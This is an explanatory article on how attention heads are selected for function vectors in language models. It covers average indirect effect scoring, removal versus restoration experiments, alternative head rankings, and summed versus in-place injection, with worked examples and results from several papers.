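# Choosing attention heads for function vectors: scoring heads one at a time, and searching over sets of heads

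## Attention heads, in-context learning and function vectors

Adding a function vector to a language model's internal state makes the model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any examples of the task in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They built each vector by adding up the average outputs of a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one word of a text to another.

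### In-context learning

Given the prompt "old → young, tall → short, wet →", a large language model will most likely continue with "dry", even though the word "opposite" isn't in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. The model infers a task from examples in its prompt and performs it without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term interchangeably with "few-shot learning" and gave GPT-3 as many examples as its prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. Work on function vectors usually uses ten. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave ten antonym pairs per prompt to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and to the newer Qwen3-4B, and both produced the expected word only about 65% of the time.

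"In-context learning" can also mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, whatever the text is about. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared this measure with accuracy on example-based tasks in 12 models and found that the two depend largely on different heads. Research on function vectors concerns the example-based kind of in-context learning.

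### The residual stream and what a head adds to it

GPT-J and the other models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of some fixed length *d*. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

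The model's prediction of the next word comes from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For that token, Todd and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block (a small network that works on one token at a time), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's *j*-th attention head.

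Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, give a compact formula for a single head's output. At token number *n* the head adds

$$a = \sum_{i \le n} p_i \, v(x_i), \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i \le n} p_i = 1$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at token *i* as the layer receives it, $v(x_i)$ is a vector that the head computes from it, typically by a matrix multiplication, and $p_i$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's output that comes from token *i*. In the antonym prompt, a head at the final arrow might put a weight of 0.4 on "young", 0.4 on "short" and the rest elsewhere. It would then add a blend of vectors, computed mostly from those two answers, to the arrow's residual stream. By the middle layers, the stream at "young" can already hold information about "old", because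 earlier heads could have moved it there, so the blend can carry information about how questions and answers relate. The heads that Todd and colleagues picked out in GPT-J attend mostly to the example answers.

The original description of the transformer hides the sum over heads. In that version each head produces a short vector, the layer stacks the short vectors end to end, and a single output matrix multiplies the whole stack. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut the matrix into blocks, one for each head:

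$$[W_1 \; W_2 \; \dots]\begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_1 r_1 + W_2 r_2 + \dots$$

The two sides are equal, so the model is unchanged. But on the right side, each head has its own output, $a_{\ell j} = W_j r_j$, a vector of the same length *d* as the residual stream.

This form makes averaging straightforward. A head's outputs on two antonym prompts are vectors in the same space, so their mean is a vector that the head could plausibly have written. Adding the outputs of heads from different layers takes a further assumption, since a layer-12 head normally writes into a stream that has already passed through layer 8. Todd and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that neighbouring layers share nearly all their terms in the formula above, and by citing an earlier finding that swapping adjacent layers of a transformer has little effect. The assumption is reasonable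 but approximate, and it concerns only the vectors. Later layers process the total nonlinearly, so the effects of two heads on the model's answer need not add up even though their outputs do.

### From a layer average to a function vector

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J on prompts that demonstrate the antonym task and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and added the average to the residual stream at the same layer. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. The new prompt contained nothing about opposites, so the information about the task must have come from the added vector.

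The layer average is a crude way to carry a task because it contains the outputs of every head and feed-forward block up to that layer, including whatever they contribute on any prompt of the same format. Across six tasks, Todd and colleagues found that a layer average raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples only from 5.5% to 9.5%, counting only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples. On prompts with correctly formatted examples whose answers had been shuffled, it raised accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%. Even misleading examples seem to supply part of what the average lacks.

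Their remedy was to keep only the heads that carry the task. If *A* is the chosen set of heads and $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$ is the average output of a head over prompts that demonstrate task *t*, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, which worked much better than the layer average.

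Todd and colleagues show that a function vector cannot work by plain arithmetic on word meanings. Suppose that adding a fixed vector *v* to any word's vector gave the vector of its opposite. Then *wet* + *v* = *dry* and *dry* + *v* = *wet*, so 2*v* = 0. This means *v* must be zero, which would make every word its own opposite. Yet a single antonym function vector works in both directions, so it must trigger further computation in later layers. Consistent with this, the vector has a strong effect in early and middle layers and almost none near the top of the model, where little computation remains.

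Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a close relative at the same time. They ran a model on a few examples followed by a dummy question, copied the residual stream at the final arrow after some middle layer, and wrote it over the stream at the arrow of a prompt that contained only the real question. Across 18 tasks and several models, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, where the bare question reached only 10–20%. The transplanted state could even override contrary evidence. When the prompt showed examples of naming the next letter of the alphabet and the state came from examples of capitalising, the model capitalised in 77% of cases. (The name "task vector" had an earlier use, for directions in the space of a model's weights, which is a different thing.)

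A task vector replaces the whole state, so it doesn't require choosing heads, while a function vector is added to the existing state. Yanaka and Yamamoto tried both and found task vectors more effective at later layers. They suggest that replacing the state can overwrite what the model has already computed, which adding to it cannot do. But function vectors are appealing because they tie the task to particular components.

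In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed function vectors for single prompts and studied how each example contributes to them. They blocked the last token's attention to all examples but one, recorded the resulting vector, and repeated this for every example. A weighted sum of these partial vectors came close to the full prompt's vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925.

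Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors are not fully abstract. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, vectors for the same relation pointed in nearly unrelated directions when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B had to continue "salty →", an antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. There is therefore no single antonym vector, because what the heads supply depends partly on the format of the prompts being averaged.

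### Removal and restoration

Experimenters test whether a head matters for a task by changing its output, in one of two opposite ways, and measuring the effect on the model's answer. Swapping the example answers in the earlier prompt, "old → young, tall → short, wet →", gives "old → short, tall → young, wet →". This is a shuffled-label prompt, and its examples no longer show the task. With invented figures, the model might give "dry" a probability of 0.60 after the original prompt and 0.05 after the shuffled one.

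To test removal, the experimenter runs the working prompt and replaces one head's output with zero or with an uninformative average. If the probability of "dry" falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the head was contributing something that the rest of the model did not make up for. To test restoration, the experimenter runs the shuffled-label prompt and replaces the head's output with its average from working antonym prompts. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head's usual output can restore part of the model's performance on the task by itself. The head in this example scores 0.10 for removal and 0.07 for restoration, but a head can score high on one test and near zero on the other.

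| | Removal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model runs on | Working prompt | Shuffled-label prompt |
| What replaces the head's output | Zero, or an average that says little about the task | The head's average output on working prompts for the task |
| What the experimenter measures | Fall in the correct answer's probability, or in accuracy | Rise in the correct answer's probability |
| Common names | Zero ablation, mean ablation, knockout | Activation patching, denoising, causal mediation analysis |

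Removal and restoration are easy to confuse because both may replace a head's output with a mean. In removal, the mean is meant to carry no information about the task at hand, so Yin and Steinhardt, for example, average over a collection of tasks. Restoration uses a mean that does carry the task information. Todd and colleagues choose their heads by restoration, scoring each head by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many prompts and tasks.

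The choice between zero and a mean affects how much damage a removal appears to do. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, looked for the constant replacement that does the least harm, and tested it in the small model GPT-2 on sentences where the model must name the correct one of two people. For the median component, the loss under this best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero and 33.0% of the loss under the mean. Any constant deletes the same information, so by their reasoning the extra loss comes from giving later layers a misleading value. A head can therefore look important under zero removal mainly because zero is an unusual output for it.

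The names used in the literature don't reliably distinguish the procedures. Li and Janson note that ablation is sometimes called "activation patching", and they list the 2023 experiments on function vectors and task vectors under "counterfactual ablation". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for patching in general. They then separate "denoising", which is used to find what restores a behaviour, from "noising", which is used to find what breaks it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, treats noising, denoising and zero ablation as three modes of "activation patching". It is safer to identify a procedure by which prompt the model was running on and what replaced the head's output than by its name.

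Yin and Steinhardt scored heads by restoration and then removed the top scorers, in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the effect with that of removing induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues had proposed induction heads as the likely source of most in-context learning. Removing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on example-based tasks more than removing induction heads did. In models above a billion parameters, removing only the induction heads that did not also rank high as function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. This is good evidence that restoration identifies heads the model relies on, but weaker evidence about which heads belong in the group, because a different selection might have done as well or better.

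### Which heads to add up

GPT-J has 448 attention heads (28 layers of 16), and Llama 2 70B has 5,120 (80 layers of 64). Todd and colleagues built their function vectors for GPT-J from ten heads. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten heads from 448, far too many to try, so researchers need a rule for choosing them. The quality of the vector depends on that rule.

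## Scoring each head separately

Todd and colleagues scored each head alone, by restoration, and kept the heads with the highest scores. Later work on function vectors mostly uses the same score, the average indirect effect (AIE), though often with different prompts or a different number of heads.

### The procedure

The first step is to find out what each head normally adds when the prompt shows the task. For each task *t*, Todd and colleagues collected 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly. They recorded every head's output at the last token and averaged it over this set of prompts, $P_t$:

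$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts end in different query words, so averaging a head's output over them removes most of the information about any one query and leaves what the prompts have in common, including the task.

The second step uses 25 shuffled-label prompts per task. Let $\tilde p$ be one of them and *y* the correct answer to its query (or the first token of the answer, if it has several). The model runs on $\tilde p$ once as it stands, which gives the probability $f(\tilde p)[y]$, and once more with one head restored at the last token. The difference between the two probabilities is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt:

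$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Only one head's output changes directly, but every later layer reads the altered residual stream, so the score includes any effect the restored output has through those layers. The word "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Here the cause is the presence of informative examples, and the intermediate step is one head.

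The last step averages over the shuffled-label prompts of each task, and then over the set *T* of tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname{mean}_{t \in T}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\tilde p \text{ for task } t}\; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

For GPT-J, *T* contains 18 tasks. Each requires the model to produce something that isn't already in the prompt, and on each, GPT-J does better with ten examples than it would by always giving the most common answer.

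Here is the calculation for one head, with invented probabilities, three tasks and two shuffled-label prompts per task:

| Task | Query and answer | Probability before | Probability after | CIE | Task mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | wet → dry | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 | |
| | loud → quiet | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| Capital | France → Paris | 0.10 | 0.22 | +0.12 | |
| | Chile → Santiago | 0.04 | 0.08 | +0.04 | 0.08 |
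| Past tense | walk → walked | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 | |
| | sing → sang | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The head's AIE is (0.05 + 0.08 − 0.01) / 3 = 0.04. Because each task counts equally, a head can score well without improving performance on one of the tasks.

After scoring every head this way, Todd and colleagues use the *k* heads with the highest AIE for all tasks, so the tasks' function vectors differ only in the average head outputs they sum. In GPT-J, nine of the ten chosen heads are in layers 8 to 15 and the tenth is in layer 24. Three of the ten behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens, and the rest do so much less or not at all.

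### What the scoring costs

Each head needs its own run on each shuffled-label prompt. GPT-J has 448 heads, so 18 tasks with 25 prompts each require 448 × 18 × 25 = 201,600 runs with a restored head. The method also needs 450 runs without a restored head and at least 1,800 runs to collect the averages. With the same tasks and prompts, the 5,120 heads of Llama 2 70B would require about 2.3 million runs with a restored head.

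Much of this computation is repeated. In these models, each token's computation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a change at the last token doesn't affect the others. An efficient implementation can store the first run and recompute only the last token, from the restored layer upwards. Gradient-based estimates of a head's effect take even less computation. The main practical argument for testing heads one at a time is that the number of runs still grows quickly when heads are tested together. GPT-J has 100,128 pairs of heads, and restoring every pair on the same 450 prompts would take about 45 million runs.

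### How informative the shuffled prompts still are

The score relies on shuffled answers hiding the task, but a model can sometimes infer the task from the query word and the kinds of words used as answers. Adler and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 208 heads. When the answers were shuffled, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.35 for antonyms and 0.28 for naming a country's currency, compared with 0.11 for past tenses and 0.04 for translation into French.

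A high starting probability leaves less room for a restored head to help. Adler and colleagues report that the ranking is noisier on tasks where the model can guess the answer. Because the room for improvement varies by task, a plain average over tasks is also influenced more by the tasks where single heads produce large changes, even though it weights every task equally.

### Small scores and a large combined effect

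The scores are small. The best head in GPT-J has an AIE of about 0.053, so restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer by about five percentage points on average. The maximum is about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues note that the top score tends to fall a little as models grow and have more heads.

The function vectors built from these heads have a large effect. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, before and after adding the vector about a third of the way up the model. Like the layer averages, these averages include only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples.

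| Model | Heads in model | Heads used | No examples: before → after | Shuffled labels: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy without examples to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Results varied widely between tasks. For a few, including synonyms and naming an athlete's sport, the vector did little for GPT-J at any layer. With the vector, GPT-J reached only about 20% accuracy on past tenses, against 83% on capital cities. The choice of heads may not explain the past-tense result, since Adler and colleagues used the same ten heads with different prompts and a different way of putting their outputs back, and GPT-J then got practically every past tense right.

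Comparing the heads' separate scores with their combined effect on accuracy doesn't show whether they do more together than the sum of what they do separately. No head in GPT-J has an AIE above 0.053, so the ten highest scores add up to less than 0.53. Together, the ten heads raise accuracy by about 52 percentage points, with or without shuffled examples. But the AIE is a change in probability over 18 tasks, while accuracy is how often the right answer comes first, over six tasks. A direct test would require restoring the ten heads together and measuring the same probability.

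Single heads sometimes have large effects. Opiełka and colleagues averaged head outputs over prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top score was 0.41 when outputs from French prompts were moved into English ones, more than ten times the highest score in Llama 2 70B. It was only 0.01 when they were moved into multiple-choice prompts. The model, tasks and corruption method all differ from those in the original work, so an AIE is useful for comparing heads within one experiment but means little as an absolute number.

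### How many heads to keep

The number of heads, *k*, has to be chosen separately from the ranking. Todd and colleagues built vectors for GPT-J from different numbers of top heads and measured accuracy on 18 tasks without examples in the prompt. For most tasks the gains began to level off at around ten heads, although some tasks continued to improve with more. They chose ten for GPT-J and increased the number roughly in proportion to model size for the larger models: 20 heads for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B. This is about 2% of the heads in most of these models and 3% in Llama 2 13B. Because this rule of thumb is extrapolated from GPT-J, the best share could well be different in another model.

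Adding more heads can also make the vector worse. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied AIE scoring to two models that take images as well as text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. As they increased *k* from 1 to 50, accuracy rose quickly, peaked at roughly 6 to 12 heads and then declined. They attribute the decline to heads far down the ranking adding output unrelated to the relation being tested.

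Opiełka and colleagues found that smaller sets worked best. They tried 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads, along with several multipliers for the added vector, and chose the combination that worked best on antonyms across three prompt formats. They chose one head for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Qwen 2.5 7B, and five for both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with multipliers of 10 or 15.

These numbers are hard to compare because increasing *k* changes what the vector contains and usually also makes it longer. A longer vector has a stronger effect on the model, so an experimenter who can multiply a five-head vector by ten may not need the length that five more heads would add. A plateau at ten heads in an unscaled sum is therefore weak evidence that exactly ten heads encode the task. Separating the two effects would require varying the number of heads while holding the vector's length fixed.

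### One list for all tasks, or a list for each

Todd and colleagues rank heads in a single list by their average score over all 18 tasks, noting that the high-scoring heads are fairly consistent across tasks. Ranking separately for each task would allow specialised heads onto the list, but each score would rest on 25 prompts instead of 450. If a head's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the standard error of its score is about 0.02 for a single task and 0.005 for all 18. The best score in the model is 0.053, so an error of 0.02 is enough to reorder much of the top ten.

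In GPT-J the two approaches mostly agree. Adler and colleagues reran the scoring for one task at a time and recovered seven of the original ten heads for antonyms, eight for capitals and seven for past tenses. For antonyms the top five were identical. In Gemma-2-2B, the same head in layer 14 came first on all six of their tasks, and the rest of the top ten came largely from a small recurring group in layers 12 to 15. Two or three heads change from list to list. Some of these probably make the list by chance and others probably because they specialize in that task, but we can't tell which from the overlap alone.

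Fu and colleagues ranked heads separately for each visual relation, such as "above", and took the top ten for each. A prompt showed four images, each with the name of one object and the name of the object in that relation to it, then a fifth image with only the first name. For the uninformative prompts, they kept the images but changed the second names so that each of the four examples showed a different relation.

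The resulting vectors did slightly better than four examples in the prompt. On test images of new objects, OpenFlamingo reached 11% accuracy with the vectors and 9.4% with the examples, while Qwen3-VL reached 23.3% with the vectors and 21.3% with the examples. These accuracies are low for a task that people find trivial. Fu and colleagues then trained the vectors directly on 1,000 images, leaving the model unchanged, and Qwen3-VL reached 72.2%. A single added vector can therefore improve that model's accuracy far more than the sum of the ten best-scoring heads did.

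Separate lists also don't guarantee distinct vectors. In OpenFlamingo, the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" all had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.90, although "above" and "below" call for different answers. These vectors seem to consist mostly of something all four relations share, perhaps the instruction to name an object in the picture. In Qwen3-VL, the similarities ranged from −0.02 to 0.56.

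### Written instructions and other formats

A prompt can specify a task by describing it, as in "Map a country to its capital city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended AIE scoring to such instructions. For each of 50 tasks, they had a large model write many candidate instructions and kept the five that worked best. As before, they averaged each head's output over 100 successful prompts and inserted that average at the same head in 25 uninformative prompts.

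A prompt with no examples has no answers to shuffle, so they made it uninformative by replacing the instruction with a random string of tokens about as probable as the original, a Wikipedia passage of similar length and probability, or an instruction for a different task. The top heads were nearly the same for all three replacements and for short and long instructions, so they averaged the scores over all of these conditions.

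The top heads depended on whether the task came from examples or from instructions. The two top-20 lists shared only seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B, both in the base models and in the versions trained to follow instructions. Two random lists would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Vectors built from the instruction heads raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

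Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other. Vectors built from instruction heads and their outputs on example prompts usually lost less accuracy than vectors built from example heads and their outputs on instruction prompts. Heads chosen with instructions therefore tend to carry usable information when the prompt contains examples, even though many of them miss the top 20 in the usual ranking by AIE on shuffled-label prompts.

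Adding both the example vector and the instruction vector usually worked better than adding either alone. This suggests that the two lists of heads supply different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much, which weakens the evidence.

Changing the format has a similar effect when the prompts still contain examples. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B separately on English, French and multiple-choice prompts. Only three heads made the top ten in all three formats, while six made it only for multiple choice. These experiments suggest that the list of top heads is fairly stable across tasks in the same format, but much less stable when the task is presented in a different form.

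### Ranking by departure from an average output

AIE scoring asks what a head does to the answer. Adler and colleagues instead ask how unusual the head's output is when the prompt shows a task. All their prompts end in a colon, as in "hot: cold, good:". From ordinary text they estimate what each head typically adds at a colon, $\hat a_{\ell j}$, and subtract it from the head's average output on the task:

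$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

Heads with longer difference vectors rank higher. The method needs one run per task prompt, plus a single pass over a body of text to estimate the typical outputs. It doesn't need shuffled-label prompts. For GPT-J, 241 colons from web pages were enough for this estimate.

In Gemma-2-2B, this ranking and the AIE ranking share only two or three of their top ten heads, depending on the task. The AIE heads sit in layers 12 to 15, the others mostly in layers 6 to 9. Adler and colleagues tested both sets on 120 queries per task without examples. They built each vector in two ways, from the heads' average outputs (the usual sum) and from the differences $r_{\ell j}$:

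| Task | AIE heads, usual sum | AIE heads, differences | Departure heads, usual sum | Departure heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country's language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country's currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither ranking is better overall. The AIE heads do clearly better on capitals, and the heads with unusual outputs do clearly better on translation. On several tasks, much of the AIE heads' disadvantage comes from how the vector is built. For past tenses, subtracting the typical output raises the score of the same ten AIE heads from 47% to 87%. The small sample may also have made the AIE ranking worse, since it used only 10 shuffled-label prompts per task instead of the 25 in the original procedure.

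Adler and colleagues checked whether the second ranking just favours heads with large outputs by ranking heads on the length of their average output, with nothing subtracted. The two lists shared five or six of their ten heads, and the unsubtracted ranking failed completely on capitals. But the full method also does badly on capitals, so that task is a poor test of the benefit of subtraction.

In GPT-J the two methods are much closer. The ranking by departure recovers seven of the ten original heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses. The two sets of heads also perform about equally well:

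| Task | Heads shared | Original ten heads | Ten heads with the largest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 7 | 86% | 84% |
| Capital | 5 | 76% | 76% |
| Past tense | 4 | 100% | 97% |

Ten random heads scored at most 1%, so not just any ten heads can do the task. For past tenses, six of the ten heads can be replaced with almost no loss. So the ten heads with the highest AIE are one of several good sets, at least in GPT-J.

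### Ranking by similarity of representations

Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that represent a relation such as "opposite" in the same way whatever the prompt looks like. They ran each model on 1,050 prompts, covering seven relations in three formats: English, another language, and multiple choice. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with a 1 for every pair that showed the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores high if its outputs on antonym prompts resemble one another across formats and differ from its outputs on prompts for other relations, such as translation.

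The score does not use the model's answer, and almost none of the top heads by this score are among those with the highest AIE. The chance figures in the table are the average overlap between two random lists of 100 heads.

| Model | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
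| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two groups of heads are largely distinct. This holds for lists as short as those used to build function vectors. In the top 100, however, the overlap is about three times what chance would give, and higher still in Qwen 2.5 72B, so the two properties are loosely associated.

Adding up the outputs of the top heads under this ranking gives a "concept vector". It has little effect on a prompt with no examples, so it is a poor substitute for a function vector, but it works when the prompt already contains some evidence of the task. In one test, an ambiguous prompt mixed antonym examples with examples of translation into French. For the input "salty", concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" in Llama 3.1 70B by 49, 54 and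 35 percentage points. Of the function vectors, only the one from English prompts had a comparable effect on "sweet" (56 points).

The AIE might have missed these heads because it is normally measured by restoring outputs in prompts of the same format they came from, which could favour format-specific heads. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B by restoring outputs across all six combinations of different formats. Between one and four of the resulting top five heads were also in the standard AIE top five, but none of the resulting heads was in the top five for similarity.

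## Putting the chosen heads back into the model

After choosing the heads and averaging their outputs, an experimenter inserts the averages back into the model. The same heads can seem to have a strong or weak effect depending on where the experimenter inserts the averages, how much they scale them, and which prompt they use.

### Summed and in-place injection

The standard method is summed injection, which adds the whole function vector $v_t$ at one layer, *m*. The residual stream at the last token becomes

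$$h'_m = h_m + \alpha \, v_t$$

where α is a scale, equal to 1 in the original work. Todd and colleagues set *m* at about a third of the model's depth because this worked well in practice. That means layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 15 in GPT-NeoX, and layers 11, 14 and 26 in the three sizes of Llama 2.

In-place injection adds each output at the head's own layer instead. For every layer *k* that contains a head from the chosen set *A*,

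$$h'_k = h_k + \sum_{j \,:\, (k,j) \in A} \bar a_{kj}^{\,t}$$

A variant substitutes the average for the head's own output. This changes the stream by $\bar a_{kj}^{\,t} - a_{kj}(p)$, where $a_{kj}(p)$ is what the head would have added on prompt *p*. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, use a mixture of the two outputs:

$$a_{kj} \leftarrow (1 - g_{kj})\, a_{kj} + g_{kj}\, \bar a_{kj}^{\,t}, \qquad 0 \le g_{kj} \le 1$$

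At *g* = 0 the head is unchanged, and at *g* = 1 its average replaces its output completely.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, build a separate weighted vector for each layer, using only that layer's heads. They argue that including heads from earlier layers would be redundant, because the stream already contains what those layers have added, and that including heads from later layers would conflict with the order in which a transformer computes.

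### A head in layer 8 and a head in layer 20

Suppose the chosen set has two heads, one in layer 8 with average output *a* and one in layer 20 with average output *b*. In an ordinary run with examples, the first head outputs something like *a*, and layers 9 and above receive it as input. The second head outputs something like *b* in layer 20, so it doesn't reach layers 10 to 19.

Now the experimenter adds *a* + *b* after layer 9 of a prompt without examples. The first output arrives one layer late, so layer 9 misses it. The second arrives eleven layers early, and layers 10 to 20 all respond to a vector that they would normally never have read. Let $F_\ell$ be everything that layer ℓ adds in response to the stream it receives. Ignoring layer 9's response to *a*, the stream after layer 20 is

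$$\text{summed:} \quad h_9 + a + b + \sum_{\ell=10}^{20} F_\ell(\text{stream containing } a \text{ and } b)$$

$$\text{in place:} \quad h_9 + a + b + \sum_{\ell=10}^{20} F_\ell(\text{stream containing } a)$$

Both streams contain *a* and *b* by this point. They differ only in what the layers in between have added, which could make the answer better or worse. Those layers might process *b* incorrectly, and the layer-20 head's output might differ because its input has changed. But adding *b* earlier also lets more layers use it, and function vectors work by triggering computation in later layers.

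For GPT-J, for example, Adler and colleagues list ten heads: two in layer 8, two in layer 9, one in each of layers 11 to 15, and one in layer 24. Adding their sum after layer 9 introduces six of the ten outputs early, five of them by two to six layers and the last by fifteen. With in-place injection, only three layers remain after layer 24 to act on that last output. It isn't obvious in advance which method should work better.

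### How the test differs from the use

The AIE test, which restores one head at a time, is closer to in-place substitution than to the usual way of using a function vector.

| | AIE test | Usual use of a function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Heads involved | One | The whole chosen set |
| The head's own output | The average replaces it | It stays, and the average is added to the stream |
| Layer | The head's own | One layer for all heads, about a third of the way up |
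| Prompt | Ten examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
| Measure | Probability of the correct answer | How often the correct answer comes first |

GPT-J's function vectors gave much higher accuracy on shuffled-label prompts than on prompts without examples. Shuffled-label prompts still show the format and the kinds of words that serve as answers, which a bare question does not. A head that supplies this information might therefore score low when tested on shuffled-label prompts but still be valuable when the prompt has no examples.

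The difference in layers could also distort the ranking. The layer-24 head in GPT-J was scored with only three layers above it, so its score doesn't measure what happens when layer 10 receives the same output.

Accuracy can also miss effects that are visible in probabilities. When Todd and colleagues added an English-to-French vector to a prompt with "wolf", the probability of "lou", the start of the correct answer "loup", rose about 500-fold, but the model still answered incorrectly. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, examined 41 antonym questions that a model got wrong after in-place injection. In 26 of them, the model produced either a synonym of the expected answer or a prefix, such as "un", that could begin a valid antonym.

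One remedy is to score heads under conditions closer to those in which their outputs will be used. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this for a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adapted to a task that requires tracking eight states. Vectors from demonstration prompts had transferred poorly, so the experimenters averaged head outputs on the kind of text they wanted to influence. To score each head, they took the difference between its average outputs in two conditions, added it at layer 12, and measured the rise in the correct token's probability. They then summed the chosen heads' differences and added eight times the total at the same layer. This removes the mismatch in layer and prompt, but it still tests heads one at a time.

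### Measured differences between the two methods

Todd and colleagues compared in-place injection with the summed vector in GPT-J, using the same ten heads on six tasks. In-place injection usually reached about the same accuracy as the summed vector did at its best layer. On shuffled-label prompts, it matched the summed vector on every task. On prompts without examples, it matched on most tasks but did worse on translation into French and better on past tenses.

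Pham and colleagues found that in-place injection was more accurate than the summed vector in all three instruction-tuned models they tested, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. For each of 47 tasks, they averaged the outputs of 20 heads on prompts that described the task in words, then tested the model on the question alone. The result held in every model, both with heads ranked by AIE and with heads ranked by a gradient-based method, and the largest gain was 15.6 percentage points. They searched for the best layer for the summed vector, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the gap.

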